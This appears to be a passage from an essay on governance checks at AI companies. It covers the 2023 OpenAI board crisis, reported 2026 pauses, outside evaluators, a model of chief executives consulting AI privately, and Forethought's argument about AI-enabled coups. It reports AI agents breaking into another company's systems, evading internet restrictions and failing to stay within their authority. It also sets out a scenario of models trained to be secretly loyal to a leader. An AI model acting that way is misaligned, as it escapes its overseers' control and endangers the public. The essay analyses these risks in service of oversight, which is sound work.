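By the next day, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier,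 also signed.

Altman was back as chief executive by Wednesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, but Altman rejoined in March 2024. By then, a law firm's review had found that the old board acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

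Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but the staff and Microsoft could leave them in charge of a company with almost no employees. Many employees also had a personal stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer of jobs then made threatening to leave much less risky.

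Sutskever described the preparations on 1 October 2025 in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He did not show Altman the memo because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

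Much of the evidence in the memo came from one person, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the other people involved. The evidence may have been accurate, but the four directors who voted against Altman relied heavily on the same source, so their agreement was worth less than four independent judgements. Sutskever also testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He was not a neutral witness, because when he testified he ran a rival AI company and still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

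The crisis leaves open whether a board can stop a popular chief executive. When Richard Nixon's attorney general refused to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor in 1973, the public knew what he had refused to do and why. OpenAI's directors gave their staff almost no reason to side with them. They were also removing a leader, which is more drastic than refusing to release one product. If they had instead refused a release and published their reasons, their decision might have survived, because it would have put the staff's shares at less risk.

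### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own work in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training, including its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company paused more work on its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authority in internal tests.

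These decisions were expensive, so they are good evidence that an AI company can stop when it wants to. They are much weaker evidence about its two-person rules, because public reports attribute them to OpenAI as a whole, and nobody seems to have published an account of a director or safety adviser overruling Altman.

Altman's personal stake may have favoured caution, because a second break-in shortly before a public share sale would have threatened his position. In that case, OpenAI would have paused even if no second person had to agree. Alternatively, the advisory group may have pressed for the pauses, and Altman may have accepted them because he expected the board's committee to insist. The rule would then have constrained him even though nobody openly refused.

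A release that Altman wanted and somebody else blocked would be a better test. OpenAI could provide evidence by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations after a delay and stating which ones the leadership rejected. If the leadership rejected none, the group might have recommended only what it expected the leadership to accept, so its early drafts would be useful too.

### Evaluators, auditors and committees

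On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that month. Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate on slowing down, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model's training and tests directly instead of relying on the company's own report. That would help with the problem the OpenAI directors described, of overseeing a chief executive who controlled what they knew. But neither company seems to have promised the evaluators a veto, and a company can presumably stop inviting an evaluator in. If she earns her living from evaluating AI companies, she could also lose other clients if she became known for blocking releases.

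Anthropic already has stricter rules for the people who review its risk reports. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, who are free to publish their disagreements. Embedded evaluators would be more independent under the same rules, and more secure if only the Trust could end their access.

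Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report omits important information. GovAI, a research organisation, calls the first condition a very high bar in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic may be close to meeting it, however. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company says it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which is one way of reaching the threshold. Even when a review is required, reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive after the decision.

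On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The government cannot enforce it in court. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Unless the accord changes this, an auditor who raised too many objections could lose the contract. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord. That person would be independent of the companies but not of Trump, who said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI.

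The board committee would add little at OpenAI, which already has one. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to The Standard, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The proposed committee could make more difference at Meta, another signatory, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes and could replace directors who refused him.

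| Check | Interests separate from the leader's? | Who can end it? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who pays them | Probably the company | No promised veto |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Yes, under its rules | The company, but the Trust must approve new reviewers | No |
| The accord's auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Probably the company | No known veto |
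| The accord's board committee | Depends on the directors' shares and who elects them | Whoever controls the board | Only if the board gives it that power |

Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, so that a chief executive could not abolish it. One objection is that OpenAI's board in 2023 had more power than any such committee would have, yet it reinstated the chief executive within five days of dismissing him. But a legal duty might have changed the board's argument with the staff, because the directors could have pointed out that any replacements would have the same duty.

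### A chief executive's private adviser

Boards may also become less independent as chief executives use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a board that both advises a chief executive and can dismiss her.

In the model, each problem the chief executive meets has difficulty x, and her knowledge is z. Both are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. She can solve the problem herself if x is no greater than z, which is true half the time. Otherwise she needs the board's help, but asking reveals that she was stuck. By Bayes' rule, this lowers the board's estimate of her knowledge from 0.50 to 0.33. A replacement's expected knowledge would be 0.50, so she risks her job by asking.

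Shareholders want the chief executive to consult the board, because otherwise she will go ahead with bad projects. They therefore choose a board that is partly friendly to her and will sometimes keep her even when it could find somebody better. This gives them more information but less monitoring.

Now suppose she has an AI system that can solve a problem she can't with probability κ (kappa). The probability that neither she nor the system can solve it, so that only the board might help, is

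(1 − κ) / 2

Without AI, this is 50%. It falls to 30% if κ is 0.4 and to 10% if κ is 0.8. She becomes less willing to ask the board as the system improves, because she can easily consult it in private and use its answer, hoping it is right, instead of admitting that she is stuck.

Shareholders respond by choosing an even friendlier board to persuade the chief executive to start asking again. This makes her job safer, so they can also pay her less. The lower pay exactly cancels her gain from the safer job, and the firm loses value because it keeps more weak chief executives.

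Ferreira and Li also consider AI that only makes her better at her own work. This makes her easier to motivate, so the firm can pay her less. But a lower salary gives her less reason to be open with the board, so shareholders again choose a friendlier board. The firm may still gain overall in this version, because she does better work.

One experiment supports the first step of the argument. Ferreira and Li cite a study by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped admitting when they did not know an answer. They answered more questions but were right less often, and became much more confident. Chief executives with a job to lose would have more reason than these participants to hide their ignorance, but also more to lose from a wrong answer.

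Ferreira and Li examine the remedy of having directors use AI as well, which helps only partly. Boards would become stricter than before only if AI improved directors' skills considerably more than the chief executive's, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

Another possible remedy is to make her use of AI less private. In the model, the firm can neither stop her from using AI nor see when she does. An AI company could log her conversations with its own models and let directors read them, though she could still use a competitor's model on her own phone.

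The model also gives a reason to separate advice from approval. Shareholders tolerate a friendly board because they want the chief executive to bring it her problems. A second signatory who approves or refuses but gives no advice does not depend on those confidences in the same way, so nobody needs to make the signatory friendlier. The signatory would still need information, which is a reason to give her an embedded evaluator.

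There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to AI companies. In the model, shareholders choose the board to maximise the firm's value, while at Anthropic trustees with no shares elect most of the directors. The model also leaves out harm to people outside the firm. And it is a theory about how boards will change, so testing it would require comparing boards before and after chief executives adopted AI.

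### A leader who needs fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out his orders, and that any of them might refuse. They argue that if AI systems could do those jobs and were loyal only to him, he would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The argument applies to the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state.

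Suppose an unlawful project needs ten engineers, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If obedient AI agents replaced eight of them, that chance would rise to 64%. The company might keep its two-person rule, but fewer people could notice or resist an order that bypassed the second signature.

Forethought describes how this could start innocently. A company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers decide these would reduce productivity. The chief executive can then order the system to make its successors secretly loyal to him, if no law forbids it. Those successors could pass the loyalty to the next generation, and eventually to systems the company sells to the armed forces.

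Replacing staff with AI would not always help a chief executive resist the board. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and forced the board to reinstate Sam Altman. A company run mostly by AI agents could have survived without them, but the directors would have needed control of the agents. If Altman had kept that control, the vote to remove him might have achieved even less.

Forethought recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups or secret loyalties, and let several independent groups test whether they do. It also recommends that companies protect models with security that works even against senior executives, and share AI capabilities with other organisations so that no small group has sole access to them. It says governments should buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough military AI to seize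 power.

Anthropic makes a similar recommendation about AI that can automate research. It suggests in its policy that companies will probably need controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on how staff may use such systems. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own.

Forethought accepts that a leader could dismantle many of these protections on the way to taking power, but argues that he could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, alone. It adds that others would be harder to remove once they worked well and people understood the reasons for them, and that protections might prevent him from ever seeing a clear opportunity to take power. These replies are more convincing for rules that somebody outside the company enforces than for a company's own policy, which its leaders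 can propose to change.

The argument also depends on AI that is far more capable than anything available when Forethought published it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research by August 2026. A company without employees would still need electricity, computer chips and customers, and its suppliers could refuse to deal with it.

AI workers might also refuse. A system trained to put the law above its owner's wishes could be harder to bribe or frighten than a human engineer. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If one model did all ten jobs in the example and refused 20% of the time, it would refuse all of them or none, so the project would go ahead 80% of the time instead of 11%. Splitting the work between two independent models would reduce this to 64%, provided the leader could not retrain either of them to obey.
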